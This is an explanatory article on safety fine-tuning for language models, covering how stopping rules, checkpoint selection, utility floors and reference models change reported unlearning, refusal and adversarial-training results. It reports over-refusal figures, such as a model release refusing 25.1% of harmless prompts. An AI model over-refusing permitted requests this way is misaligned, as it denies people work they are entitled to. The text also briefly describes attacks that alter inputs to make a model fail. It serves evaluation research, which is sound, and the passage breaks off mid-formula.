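# How stopping rules and target choices in safety fine-tuning shape the reported results

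## Safety fine-tuning and the choices behind a reported score

Safety fine-tuning is extra training to make an already trained AI model forget, refuse or resist something. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. At each small step of training, an algorithm computes a loss, a number that is high when the model's output is far from what the trainers want. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss. Fine-tuning repeats this procedure with far less data and a narrower goal.

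Researchers usually report the outcome of safety fine-tuning as one or two scores from one saved version of the model. A version saved slightly earlier or later in the same run would have scored differently. A method's reported score therefore depends on both the method and decisions about when to stop training, what target to match, and how much general ability the model must keep.

### Three kinds of training

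Unlearning aims to remove the influence of chosen data or knowledge from a model without retraining it from scratch. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, call such retraining prohibitively expensive for models with billions of parameters. The trainers supply a forget set, the data whose influence should be removed, and usually a retain set, the data whose influence should stay. They then train the model to be worse at reproducing the forget set while trying to keep its behaviour on the retain set steady. Evaluators question the model about the target material, and about other subjects to see what else it lost.

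Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The training data pairs harmful prompts with safe answers and harmless prompts with helpful ones, and training makes the model more likely to give those answers. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) built both kinds of prompt from the same sentence templates, filling one slot with harmful words to make a harmful request or with innocent words to make its harmless twin. Evaluators measure the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful prompts that get unsafe help, and the false refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses three test sets for each measure. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) describes refusal training as teaching a model to avoid certain outputs while the underlying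 capability remains.

Adversarial training feeds the model inputs that an attacker has altered to make it fail. It began with classifiers, such as programs that label images, and researchers now apply it to language models too. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, set it out as two nested optimisations. In simplified form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\tilde{x}\in \mathcal{A}(x)} L_{\theta}(\tilde{x})\Big]$$

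Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an ordinary input, 𝒜(x) for the set of altered versions of x the attacker may use, and L for the loss. The inner step searches for the alteration that raises the loss most, and the outer step updates θ to reduce the loss on it. For a classifier, the usual measure is robust error, the share of test inputs it gets wrong under an attack of fixed strength. For a language model, the alteration might be a strange suffix or a rephrasing, and the measure is again attack success. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) reports both attack success and general helpfulness scores, and uses ordinary conversations as a retain set during training to protect helpfulness.

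### Checkpoints, reference models and utility

The starting model is the model before safety fine-tuning. A checkpoint is a saved copy from one point in training, and the stopping rule decides when training ends or which checkpoint goes into the results. Applying the rule can involve choosing among many checkpoints. For *ShadowBench* (2026), a test of whether unlearned models have really forgotten, the experimenters ran each unlearning method at five learning rates (the size of each training step) for up to three epochs, or passes through the data, and saved a checkpoint after every epoch. They then discarded checkpoints that still named the target when asked directly and those whose general behaviour had collapsed. Each model that went on to the main test was selected from up to fifteen checkpoints for its method.

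A reference model is any model that serves as a standard of comparison or as an anchor during training. The starting model often fills the role. Akhondzadeh and colleagues, for instance, penalise drift on harmless prompts away from a frozen copy of the model. The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities p that the fine-tuned model gives to each possible output v with the probabilities q from the reference model:

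$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The divergence between the fine-tuned model and the reference model is zero when the two agree. If the reference model refuses a certain prompt 10% of the time and the fine-tuned model refuses it 50% of the time, and refusing or complying are the only outcomes, the divergence is about 0.51.

In unlearning, the reference is the retain model, which went through the same training but never saw the forget set. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, define the task as bringing the unlearned model's outputs as close as possible to those of the retain model. A method can miss this goal by under-unlearning, which leaves too much of the forget set's influence in place, or by over-unlearning, which changes the model so much that it behaves unlike one that never saw the data.

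Membership inference, one test for remaining influence, predicts whether given data was in the training set. Its score, the AUC, is 0.5 when the test does no better than chance. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) accepts a checkpoint only if the AUC lies between 0.45 and 0.55, because a value near 0 separates forgotten from unseen records just as sharply as a value near 1. A broken model can also pass this test, so a further check compares the change in the model's loss, on both the forget set and the retain set, with the change that exact retraining produces.

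Utility is the general ability a model should keep. Each team picks its own tests of it, such as school mathematics, general knowledge or fluent prose, so the term is less definite than it sounds. A utility floor is the minimum utility a model must keep for its result to count.

### Why one run passes through many results

In all three kinds of training the loss commonly has two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{safety}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{keep}}$$

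One part of the training objective rewards forgetting, refusing or resisting, and the other, weighted by λ, rewards behaving as before. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), which concerns refusal, describes λ as controlling the trade-off between safety and utility. The two parts often pull the same parameters in opposite directions, which Ren and colleagues call a gradient conflict. A step that improves forgetting can therefore damage what the retain set was meant to protect.

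Knowledge inside a model also overlaps, so a model that unlearns anthrax can lose some ordinary microbiology. Rinberg and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods that target dangerous biology, then tested the resulting models on about 353,000 questions, ranging from closely to distantly related to that target. Accuracy fell under every method. The loss was largest close to the target and shrank with distance, though for some methods it stayed large throughout. Refusal has a similar problem, because harmless requests can look like harmful ones. Neuwinger and colleagues found that one 8-billion-parameter release of the open model Apertus gave unsafe help on 10.1% of translated harmful prompts and refused 10.2% of harmless ones. Version 1.5 gave unsafe help on 1.9% and refused 25.1% of the harmless prompts. The two releases may differ in more than their safety training, so the comparison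 illustrates the pattern but doesn't establish its cause.

As training continues, safety tends to rise and utility to fall, so each checkpoint has a different balance of the two. A method's trade-off curve is the set of pairs of safety and utility levels it reaches as its training length or settings vary. Its operating point is the single point at which someone reports or releases a model.

Lowering attack success usually raises false refusals, but not always. Neuwinger and colleagues found that training on their matched prompts lowered both. The pattern can also disappear when finished models are compared. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 models and reports a correlation of −0.03 between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones. On one benchmark, Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both (0.80% and 0.16%), while Airavata-7B had high rates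 of both (40.70% and 11.70%). A trade-off could still exist within each training run, because each finished model is one point on its own trade-off curve, and some curves are better than others.

### An invented comparison

The figures below are invented. Two unlearning methods, A and B, start from the same model, and each saves a checkpoint every hundred steps.

| Steps | A: target knowledge removed | A: utility kept | B: target knowledge removed | B: utility kept |
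|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 98% | 40% | 99% |
| 200 | 85% | 90% | 70% | 96% |
| 300 | 97% | 70% | 88% | 92% |

Method A has removed more at any given number of steps, so it will rank first in any paper that compares the two methods after equal training, whichever row the paper uses.

With a utility floor of 90%, A's best admissible checkpoint is at step 200, with 85% removed. B can go on to step 300 and reach 88%, so B wins by three points. If the floor is lowered to 70%, A's last checkpoint also qualifies, and A wins again, 97% to 88%, without any new training.

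B's narrow win is also sensitive to small changes in the rule. A's checkpoint at step 200 is exactly at the 90% utility floor. If the floor were 91%, that checkpoint would no longer qualify, A's result would come from its first checkpoint, with 60% of the target knowledge removed, and B's lead would grow from 3 points to 28. Most of that increase comes from saving checkpoints so rarely. Linear interpolation between A's first two checkpoints estimates that a model with 91% of its utility would have lost about 82% of the target knowledge.

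So far more removal has always counted as better. Suppose instead that the goal is to match a retain model, and that the retain model scores like one with 85% of the knowledge removed, because a model can guess or infer some answers it never saw. A at step 200 is then exactly right, and B at step 300 has over-unlearned by three points. A wins under the same 90% floor that favoured B. (A copy of B from around step 283 would probably have hit the target too, with more utility left, but nobody saved one.)

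Published rankings can also depend on which scores are combined. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight unlearning methods on one benchmark using the harmonic mean of three scores: forgetting, utility, and closeness to the retain model under membership inference. A harmonic mean is close to zero if any one score is. GradDiff, an older baseline, scored 0.97 for forgetting and 0.79 for utility but only 0.003 for closeness, so its combined score was 0.009, the worst of the eight. With closeness left out, the same model scored 0.87 and ranked first, while SimNPO, the previous winner, dropped to sixth. The retain model scored only 0.31 for forgetting, which suggests how far GradDiff had overshot the target.

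The rule for choosing a checkpoint can also change how effective fine-tuning appears. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) studied how much safety survives fine-tuning that teaches a skill. They trained with SafeLoRA, a technique for protecting safety. From checkpoints across several settings and epochs, they picked the one with the fewest harmful answers and the one with the highest accuracy. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learning school mathematics, the safest checkpoint had 49.7% accuracy and 2.5% harmful answers, compared with 67.8% and 3.2% for the most accurate. The starting model already solved 45.9% of the problems, so the training looks nearly useless if the safest checkpoint is reported and very effective if the most accurate one is.

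On science questions, the rule for choosing a checkpoint determined whether SafeLoRA looked safer than ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 3.6% harmful answers, compared with 3.3% for the safest SafeLoRA checkpoint and 6.7% for the most accurate one. The difference in SafeLoRA's favour is about six answers out of 1,840, so it deserves little weight. It also comes from comparing SafeLoRA's safest checkpoint with the most accurate checkpoint from ordinary fine-tuning, which gives SafeLoRA an advantage.

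### Incomparable or gamed

Two results are incomparable when the researchers behind them made different choices, so the difference between the scores does not show which method is better. A result is gamed when someone made a choice because it made the result look good. The printed numbers can be identical in both cases. Suppose the researchers who developed method B report a win under a 90% floor. They may have taken that floor from an earlier benchmark before training anything, or they may have tried five floors and kept the one that made their method look best. To tell which happened, readers need evidence of how the researchers chose the floor, such as a dated plan, a log of all the runs, or a list of the rules they tried and dropped.

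In *The garden of forking paths*, the statisticians Gelman and Loken (2013) discuss significance tests, mostly in psychology, but their distinctions also apply to safety fine-tuning. Researchers can fix their analysis in advance, or they can "fish" by running many analyses and reporting the best. Between these, they can run a single analysis that seems reasonable given their data, when different data would have led them to another, equally reasonable one. Gelman and Loken think this last practice is common, and that researchers who follow it hear criticism as an accusation of fishing. A team that looks at its training curves and then settles on a sensible floor is doing the same thing. It has not cheated, but its score still depends partly on that choice.

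Vishnubhotla and colleagues note that the original experiments for SafeLoRA and SaLoRA, two similar and highly cited methods, differ in which layers of the model they train, in learning rate and in number of epochs. They also use different harmful questions and different judges of the answers. A reader therefore cannot rank the two methods from their published scores, though nothing in these differences points to gaming.

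Firmer evidence about selection comes from outside safety research. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, let a few companies test several models privately and submit only the score of the version they preferred. In simulations, testing ten private variants raised the best score by about 100 points. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) cites the best-known instance, in which Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before one release and put out the best. The Arena's policy allowed this, and the private tests are a record of how the choice was made. Outsiders seldom have such a record, so they see the winning score but not the number of attempts behind it.

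Authors can make their reported scores more credible by fixing the stopping rule early. *H2DF* (2026), which presents an unlearning method, used 200 validation examples to choose the checkpoint at which the share of examples still below a preset lower target was closest to one half. This choice was made before the full held-out evaluation, so the reported scores could not influence it. The paper calls the rule a practical heuristic, and another team could reasonably prefer a different one. The range of 0.45 to 0.55 in *Deletion You Can Check* offers weaker assurance because it was set before the confirmatory runs but not before the exploratory ones, whose results could still have influenced the limits.

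## When to stop unlearning

The simplest unlearning loss runs ordinary training backwards. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives any passage y that might follow a prompt x a probability π(y | x), the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens. Ordinary training raises this probability for the training text. Gradient ascent lowers it for the forget set D_f by minimising

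$$L_{\text{GA}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Gradient ascent unlearns a passage by minimizing the logarithm of its probability, which has no lowest value. Cutting the probability from 50% to 25% reduces this loss by 0.69. Cutting it from one in a million to one in two million reduces the loss by the same amount, though nobody would notice the difference in the model's output. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the push against a token has size 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability, so it is strongest when the token has almost disappeared. In the paper's gradient ascent run, the loss on the retain set exploded within tens of steps, utility fell to zero and the model produced noise. The paper calls gradient ascent "a degenerate boundary case, not a method" and leaves it out of the main comparison for that reason.

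Gradient difference (GradDiff) adds ordinary training on the retain set D_r:

$$L_{\text{GD}}=\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The retain term cannot fall below zero, but the forget term can fall without limit, so their sum generally can too. Training may or may not settle where the two terms balance.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) puts a floor under the forget term. It compares the current model with the starting model π₀ through the log-ratio r = log[π_θ(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], and minimises

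$$L_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log\sigma(-\beta r)\big]$$

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) and β is a constant. At the first step r is zero and the push equals that of gradient ascent. After that it shrinks in proportion to σ(βr). With β = 0.1, a passage that has become about 22,000 times less likely (r = −10) still gets 54% of the original push. At r = −50, which a fifty-token passage reaches once each token is on average 2.7 times less likely, the push is down to about 1%. The loss starts at 13.9 and approaches zero without reaching it, so NPO slows down but never finishes.

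Slowing unlearning down may not be enough to preserve the knowledge a model should keep. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) ran gradient ascent and NPO, both without a retain term, on a benchmark built from BBC news articles. Both methods ended with scores of zero for reciting the target articles, for knowing their contents, and for knowing the articles the model was supposed to keep. The starting model had scored 54.9 for knowing the articles it was supposed to keep.

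The stopping rule is part of the unlearning method. Gradient ascent stopped after ten steps produces a very different model from gradient ascent stopped after a thousand, even with the same loss function, so reporting only that gradient ascent was used doesn't identify the model.

### Counting epochs

The most common rule is to fix the number of epochs in advance. This requires no extra data, saved checkpoints or evaluation during training. Its weakness is that the amount a model forgets in an epoch varies.

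Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), who organised the public unlearning contest SemEval-2025 Task 4, ran their baselines on both contest models for 10 epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001. This over-unlearned the 7-billion-parameter model and under-unlearned the 1-billion-parameter model. A reader who saw results for only one model would therefore think the baselines too destructive or too weak, depending on the model's size.

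The learning rate matters as much as the epoch count. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, tested unlearning on models that take both images and text. One method, IDK, trains the model to say it doesn't know when asked about the forget set. They ran it on questions about fruit for eight epochs at each of four learning rates. Accuracy on the forget set was almost unchanged at the three lower rates and fell only at the highest.

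When methods share a learning rate, the choice of rate can also reverse their ranking. Chew and colleagues compared RMU, which scrambles a model's internal activity on forget-set inputs, with KL Min, which combines gradient ascent with a KL penalty for diverging from the starting model on retain data. RMU was clearly better at a rate of 0.00001, where KL Min seemed to do nothing, but KL Min was better by a wide margin at 0.00005.

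When to stop also depends on where the model's knowledge came from. Many benchmarks first teach a model invented facts by fine-tuning and then test whether a method can remove them. Chew and colleagues found that, under NPO with identical settings, knowledge of these facts dropped sharply within the first epoch, while knowledge from the model's original training faded much more slowly. The gap was smaller when they averaged over eight methods, partly because some methods removed nothing and others badly damaged the model. An epoch count tuned on invented biographies is still likely too low for real ones.

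Published epoch counts also do not transfer well between laboratories. Di Gennaro and colleagues used other teams' code and recommended settings, but in some cases needed more epochs than recommended to reproduce the reported balance of forgetting and retention.

### Matching text the model never saw

Jang and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, gave gradient ascent the end point that its loss lacks. They reasoned that a model can predict part of any ordinary text, including text it has never seen, so forgetting a passage shouldn't mean getting every token wrong. One of their two measures is memorisation accuracy, the share of positions in a passage of T tokens at which the model's top guess is the true next token:

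$$\text{MA}(y)=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\mathbf{1}\big\{\arg\max_v \pi_\theta(v\mid y_{<t})=y_t\big\}$$

To compute the other measure, extraction likelihood, the trainers prompt the model with the opening of the passage and count how many short runs of tokens in its continuation also occur in the real text. Before unlearning, they average both measures over text the model never trained on. They then run gradient ascent and keep measuring the target passage. Once both its scores are at or below those averages, they count the passage as forgotten and stop training.

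The rule needs text that was certainly absent from training, which is hard to guarantee for a model trained on much of the internet. It also relies on an average that may suit the target badly. Suppose a model correctly predicts 30% of tokens in unseen text overall, but 60% in unseen legal boilerplate and 5% in unseen lists of phone numbers. Stopping at 30% pushes accuracy on a licence agreement far below that of a model that never saw it, and leaves a list of phone numbers substantially memorised. The phone numbers are presumably what someone asked to remove. The threshold also does not measure utility, so a model can pass it after losing much of its general ability.

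Kurmanji and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, use a closer comparison. Their method, SCRUB, trains a model so that its outputs differ from those of a frozen copy of itself on the forget set and match them on the retain set. In the version with rewinding, they save a checkpoint after every epoch and let the run finish. They then take the error on unseen examples of the same kind as the forget set (other photographs of cats, for instance, if the forget set is photographs of cats) and go back to the checkpoint whose error on the forget set is closest to it. They do this to protect privacy, since over-unlearning can also reveal that a record was in the training data.

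A threshold rule and rewinding can select different checkpoints even with the same target. Suppose that for the hypothetical method B, the target set using unseen data is 75% removed. A threshold rule skips step 200 (70%) and selects step 300 (88%), 13 points above the target. Rewinding selects step 200, 5 points below it.

Comparable unseen data is easy to find for photographs of cats but very hard to find for one patient's medical history. Matching an average can also hide large errors in both directions, since a checkpoint that fully retains half the records and has over-unlearned the other half may have exactly the right mean. If the reference error comes from a model that unlearning has already damaged, the reference is too high, and the rule will select a damaged checkpoint.

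### Retain score minus forget score

Chew and colleagues chose checkpoints with a single number. They trained for eight epochs, and after each one they took the model's average score on the retain set and subtracted its average score on the forget set. The reported checkpoint is the epoch with the largest difference. This needs no unseen data and no retain model, and it takes utility into account. On the invented runs, where the forget score is whatever percentage of target knowledge remains, it gives these results:

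| Checkpoint | Utility minus remaining knowledge | Same, with remaining knowledge counted three times |
|---|---|---|
| A, step 100 | 98 − 40 = 58 | −22 |
| A, step 200 | 90 − 15 = 75 | 45 |
| A, step 300 | 70 − 3 = 67 | 61 |
| B, step 100 | 99 − 60 = 39 | −81 |
| B, step 200 | 96 − 30 = 66 | 6 |
| B, step 300 | 92 − 12 = 80 | 56 |

With equal weights, the reported checkpoint is step 200 for A and step 300 for B, and B scores higher, 80 to 75. If remaining knowledge counts three times as much as utility, A's reported checkpoint moves to step 300 and A scores higher, 61 to 56. A's checkpoint changes once remaining knowledge counts about 1.7 times as much as utility, and A overtakes B at about 2.4 times.

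Setting the weight to one is a choice to trade one point of useful ability for one point of target knowledge. That may be too much ability to lose for removing an out-of-date biography and far less than removing instructions on culturing a pathogen would justify. The training data can't determine the right weight. Whoever chooses it is judging how much lost usefulness is acceptable to reduce harm from the remaining knowledge, and should state that judgment.

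Weighting the scores equally within each average also, in effect, gives most of the credit for suppressing the kinds of answers the model was already good at. Chew and colleagues average six scores, covering multiple-choice, fill-in-the-blank and free-form answers, each with and without an image. Before unlearning, the model LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 74.9 on held-out multiple-choice questions about forget-set images, but only 15.8 on free-form answers about them. Reducing the multiple-choice score to zero would therefore add about 12 points to the difference, while reducing the free-form score to zero would add less than 3.

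The formula also has no lower limit on the forget score. Random guessing among four options is right about 25% of the time, but the GradDiff checkpoint on LLaVA got 4.3% of the image questions right and none of the text-only ones. The drop from 25% to 4% counts as further progress under the formula, although it is over-unlearning, since a model never trained on the subjects would score higher. GradDiff came first in the overall LLaVA ranking, which used the same kind of difference on held-out questions, even though its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about retained images had dropped from 72.3% to 48.5%.

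Chew and colleagues computed the selection scores on the same examples they trained on. Although they argue that such scores overstate both forgetting and retention, they had only five training images per concept and could not spare any for a validation set. This method keeps the test questions out of the selection, but it means choosing epochs based on optimistic scores.

### Rules that work during training

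Saving every checkpoint and testing them all afterwards takes a lot of storage and compute for large models. Two methods from 2026 instead set the stopping point during training.

Di Gennaro and colleagues built theirs, MASC, around whether the original wording still dominates the model's predictions. They give the model the true text up to some point in a forget-set passage and look at its raw scores z for the next token. They compare the original token y_t with its k strongest rivals, the set S_k:

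$$\tilde p_t=\frac{e^{z(y_t)}}{e^{z(y_t)}+\sum_{v\in S_k}e^{z(v)}}$$

A token is still dominant if this share is above a threshold ρ. The loss pushes down tokens that are dominant or nearly dominant and does not push down the others, while a KL penalty keeps the model's behaviour on the retain set close to what it was at the start. At intervals during training, the program computes the fraction of dominant tokens in a small sample of forget-set passages (8 to 16 passages in the experiments). Training stops when that fraction first reaches a tolerance α or falls below it.

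The rule bounds the probability that the model reproduces a whole passage word for word. If at most a fraction α of the passage's T tokens are dominant, that probability is at most ρ raised to the power (1 − α)T, with the exponent rounded up. On TOFU, a benchmark of questions about made-up authors, ρ was 0.7 and α was 0.475, which gives a bound of 2% for a twenty-token answer. For a five-token answer, such as a name, the bound is a weak 34%. It applies only to passages that meet the condition, whereas training stops based on an average over a sample, so some passages may be well above the bound. It also covers only exact wording, and Di Gennaro and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't control whether the model can paraphrase what it was supposed to forget.

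The stopping point was fairly stable. On TOFU it came after an average of 80 steps over five random seeds, with a standard deviation of 6.5. The run took 88 seconds, against 542 for SimNPO, a variant of NPO that needs no reference model. The quality of the stopping point depended on the data. On passages from the Harry Potter books, the model trained with MASC scored 30.9 on knowledge of the target text, almost the same as the retain model's 30.3, and 65.3 on retained knowledge, against 68.7. On the news articles the rule again fired as designed, but much too late. Knowledge of the target text ended at 19.4, against the retain model's 32.6, and retained knowledge fell to 23.1 from the starting model's 54.9.

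MASC replaces the choice of an epoch with the choice of α, which Di Gennaro and colleagues set to 0.475 for TOFU, 0.55 for the news articles and 0.10 for the books. They show that different tolerances pick out different points on the trade-off curve, so a reader needs to know how they arrived at these values. The number of rivals matters too. With k = 10, a TOFU run stopped at step 82 and scored 0.70 for how far its answers differed from the originals. With k = 1,000 it stopped at step 74 and scored 0.37, at almost the same utility. More rivals make a larger combined total, so the original token loses its dominance on paper while the model still favours it. (Some of the gap may come from the loss, which also uses k.)

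The rule doesn't transfer directly to other methods. Over the same amount of training, the fraction of dominant tokens fell steadily under MASC but stayed near its initial value under GradDiff and SimNPO, so under this rule both would have trained until their budgets ran out.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, derive their stopping signal from gradients. A gradient is the direction in parameter space that raises a loss fastest. Let g_f be the gradient of the forget-set loss and g_r the gradient of the retain-set loss. Unlearning needs steps that raise the forget-set loss without raising the retain-set loss. If g_f and g_r point in nearly the same direction, there may be no such step.

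Their method, HAMU, makes this exact. The user sets Q, the least amount by which each step must raise the forget loss, and the learning rate determines R, the longest step allowed. With θ as the angle between the gradients, and treating both losses as straight lines over so short a step, no acceptable step exists when θ is below 90° and

$$Q > R\,\lVert g_f\rVert \sin\theta$$

With the default Q, and both gradients at the maximum length of one that Chen and colleagues allow, training stops when the angle between them falls below 30°. A user who asks for nearly twice as much forgetting per step (Q = 0.9R) stops at 64°, and one who asks for a fifth as much (Q = 0.1R) can continue down to about 6°. Chen and colleagues let users set Q to suit their needs, so the stopping point again depends on a number that someone picks.

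The condition depends only on the next step, not on how much the model has forgotten so far. If the forget and retain sets are very similar, it can be met before training starts, so nothing is removed. If they have little in common, training can continue well past the point where the model resembles one that never saw the data, because the retain loss isn't rising.

Evidence for the rule comes mainly from a small image classifier. In 25-epoch runs, the two gradients became harder to reconcile as unlearning went on, and the rule ended training around the time the results began to deteriorate. In one case it stopped training slightly after that point, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the straight-line approximation. They suggest stopping a little before the condition is met. They switched the rule off in some experiments to show the hardest cases in full. In the language-model experiments,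 they instead ended a run when the forget loss dropped below 0.1 or the retain loss rose above 0.4, with both starting near 0.3. These are the usual hand-set limits, so the gradient rule's value for language models remains largely untested.

### When an earlier stop does not help

All these rules assume that the run passes through a good checkpoint, so a defender of the method can always blame a poor result on stopping too late. Yin and colleagues tested this assumption for Margin Calibration, an extra stage of training that they apply after unlearning to make the forgotten material harder to recover. They track progress by a margin, which is the gap in log-probability between the correct token and the most likely alternative at the most uncertain point of each answer, and compare it with the retain model's margin. A negative difference means the correct answer is weaker than in the retain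 model.

The default is 80 steps. Yin and colleagues also tried 20 and 40 steps, and stopping once the difference reached −2, −5 or −10. In other runs they kept the 80 steps but strengthened the KL penalty that keeps the model close to a reference model on unrelated instructions. The results below are for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model previously treated with GradDiff. The last column is the overlap between the model's answers and the true answers after an attacker retrains the model on twenty forgotten examples, so lower is better.

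| Setting | Utility | Overlap after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 80 steps (default) | 0.109 | 0.158 |
| 40 steps | 0.000 | 0.029 |
| 20 steps | 0.000 | 0.201 |
| Stop at −10 | 0.000 | 0.102 |
| Stop at −5 | 0.000 | 0.272 |
| Stop at −2 | 0.000 | 0.222 |
| 80 steps, KL weight 0.2 instead of 0.05 | 0.221 | 0.049 |
| 80 steps, KL weight 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.027 |

All five shorter runs had zero utility, even though the shortest stopped with the margin at around −2, compared with −91 in the full run. Changing the loss instead of the stopping time did help, as a KL weight of 0.2 doubled utility and made the forgotten answers harder to recover. Yin and colleagues conclude that the loss was acting on the wrong tokens, ones that the forgotten answers share with ordinary text.

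SimNPO showed a similar pattern, with a utility of 0.179 after the full run and between 0.002 and 0.079 after the shorter ones. If the shorter runs resemble the early part of the full run, utility fell quickly and then partly recovered, so stopping at the first sign of damage would have ended the run at one of its worst points. Timing hardly matters for some other methods. For a model that had been through UNDIAL, which trains a model towards a flattened version of its own predictions, stopping at −10 did slightly better than the default on both measures.

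The sweep covers only one small model and one benchmark. It varies the length of the added stage but not of the GradDiff training before it, so stopping GradDiff earlier might still have helped. The utility score is the harmonic mean of nine measurements, so one very low result could account for the 0.000.

The results of Chew and colleagues support the same conclusion in a different way. They searched over learning rates and epochs for the best version of plain gradient ascent on LLaVA. On held-out multiple-choice questions with images, the selected version lost 10 points of accuracy on the forget set (74.9% to 64.8%) and 11 on the retain set (72.3% to 61.0%). When a run lowers accuracy equally on both sets, the retain score minus the forget score stays the same throughout, so choosing a different epoch cannot improve that difference.

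Incomplete forgetting isn't always caused by stopping at the wrong time. Yin and colleagues measured the margins of 14 unlearning methods at three model sizes, and in 41 of the 42 cases the finished model still favoured the answers it was meant to forget more than the retain model did. They argue that more epochs would not close the gap, because training settles where the retain term balances the forget term. Their argument depends on assumptions about the retain term that they could confirm directly in 34 of the 42 cases.

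## Which model an unlearned model should match

Yin and colleagues judged unlearned models by comparing them with a retain model. Others might have judged the same models by how often they still gave the answers they were meant to forget, or by whether an attacker could tell that the forget set had been in the training data. A training run usually reaches its best score on each of these tests at a different step, so a stopping rule means little until researchers specify what the unlearned model should be like.

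### Four possible targets

The usual formal target is the retain model. Another is chance-level membership inference, an AUC of 0.5. A developer can also aim for a model that says "I don't know" when asked about the forget set. The crudest target is a model that reproduces as little of the forget set as possible.

The right target depends on why someone wants the data removed. A person who asks a company to delete their records is asking for the retain model, the model that would exist without those records. A developer worried about weapons may want a model with less knowledge than the retain model, which might still produce a dangerous recipe from the chemistry left in its training data. A company whose chatbot answers questions about real people may prefer "I don't know" to a retain model's guesses, because some of them would be false.

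Low recall and closeness to the retain model conflict once training has gone past the retain model. Let k be the share of forget-set questions the unlearned model gets right, and k_R the share the retain model gets right. Simple scores for the two targets are

$$S_{\text{low}} = 1-k, \qquad S_{\text{match}} = 1-|k-k_R|$$

The low-recall score, S_low, and the matching score, S_match, both rise as k falls towards k_R. Over-unlearning pushes k below k_R, which raises S_low further and lowers S_match by the same amount.

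The value of k_R can be high. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a NeurIPS 2023 contest in which teams had to make an age predictor forget some of the people whose photographs it had been trained on. A model retrained without those people still predicted the right age class for 85.6% of their photographs. An unlearned model that misclassified all of these photographs would have an S_low of 1 and an S_match of 0.14.

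Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, found the same conflict in image generators that had to forget Van Gogh's style. The unlearning method ESD scored 100% on their recall measure, the share of images that a classifier no longer recognised as Van Gogh. But ESD's images had no particular style, whereas retain models that had never seen Van Gogh's style produced images in a consistent wrong style when asked for it, with a lot of brown and blue and wavy backgrounds, whichever random seed the training had used.

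Cho and colleagues measured the distance between models with FADE, which adds the KL divergences in both directions and can only be approximated for image generators. The starting model was 108 away from the retain model and the ESD model was 209 away, while two retain models with different seeds were only 1.9 apart. By this measure, ESD moved the model further from the target. The blank style is also a clue to the deletion, because users who notice that a generator produces bland images only for Van Gogh can guess that his style was removed.

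A model that replies "I don't know" fails to match the retain model in a similar way. Cho and colleagues asked language models for the profession of an invented author's father. A retain model's most common guesses were videographer and dermatologist. A model unlearned with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour some answers over others, had "My understanding doesn't cover that subject" among its likeliest replies. The retain model gave that reply a probability below one in 10³¹. If the goal is to match the retain model, the DPO model's reply is a failure, though many users would think it the better answer.

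Low recall can also hide under-unlearning, because most recall measures check for particular wording. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a case in which NPO cut the probability of the true answer from 0.98 to 0.06 and the overlap with it from 1.00 to 0.20, but the reply still contained sensitive details, such as the word "English".

### Forget quality, step by step

The best-known attempt to score closeness to a retain model is forget quality, which Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) introduced with their benchmark in *TOFU*. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write twenty questions and answers about each, then fine-tuned language models on all 4,000 pairs. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of these authors (40, 200 or 400 questions). They made the retain model by fine-tuning the same original model on the remaining authors, which takes little compute because the invented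 facts appear only in the fine-tuning data.

The calculation starts with a truth ratio for each forget-set question. It compares the probability of wrong answers with that of the right one:

$$R=\frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}P(\hat a_i\mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

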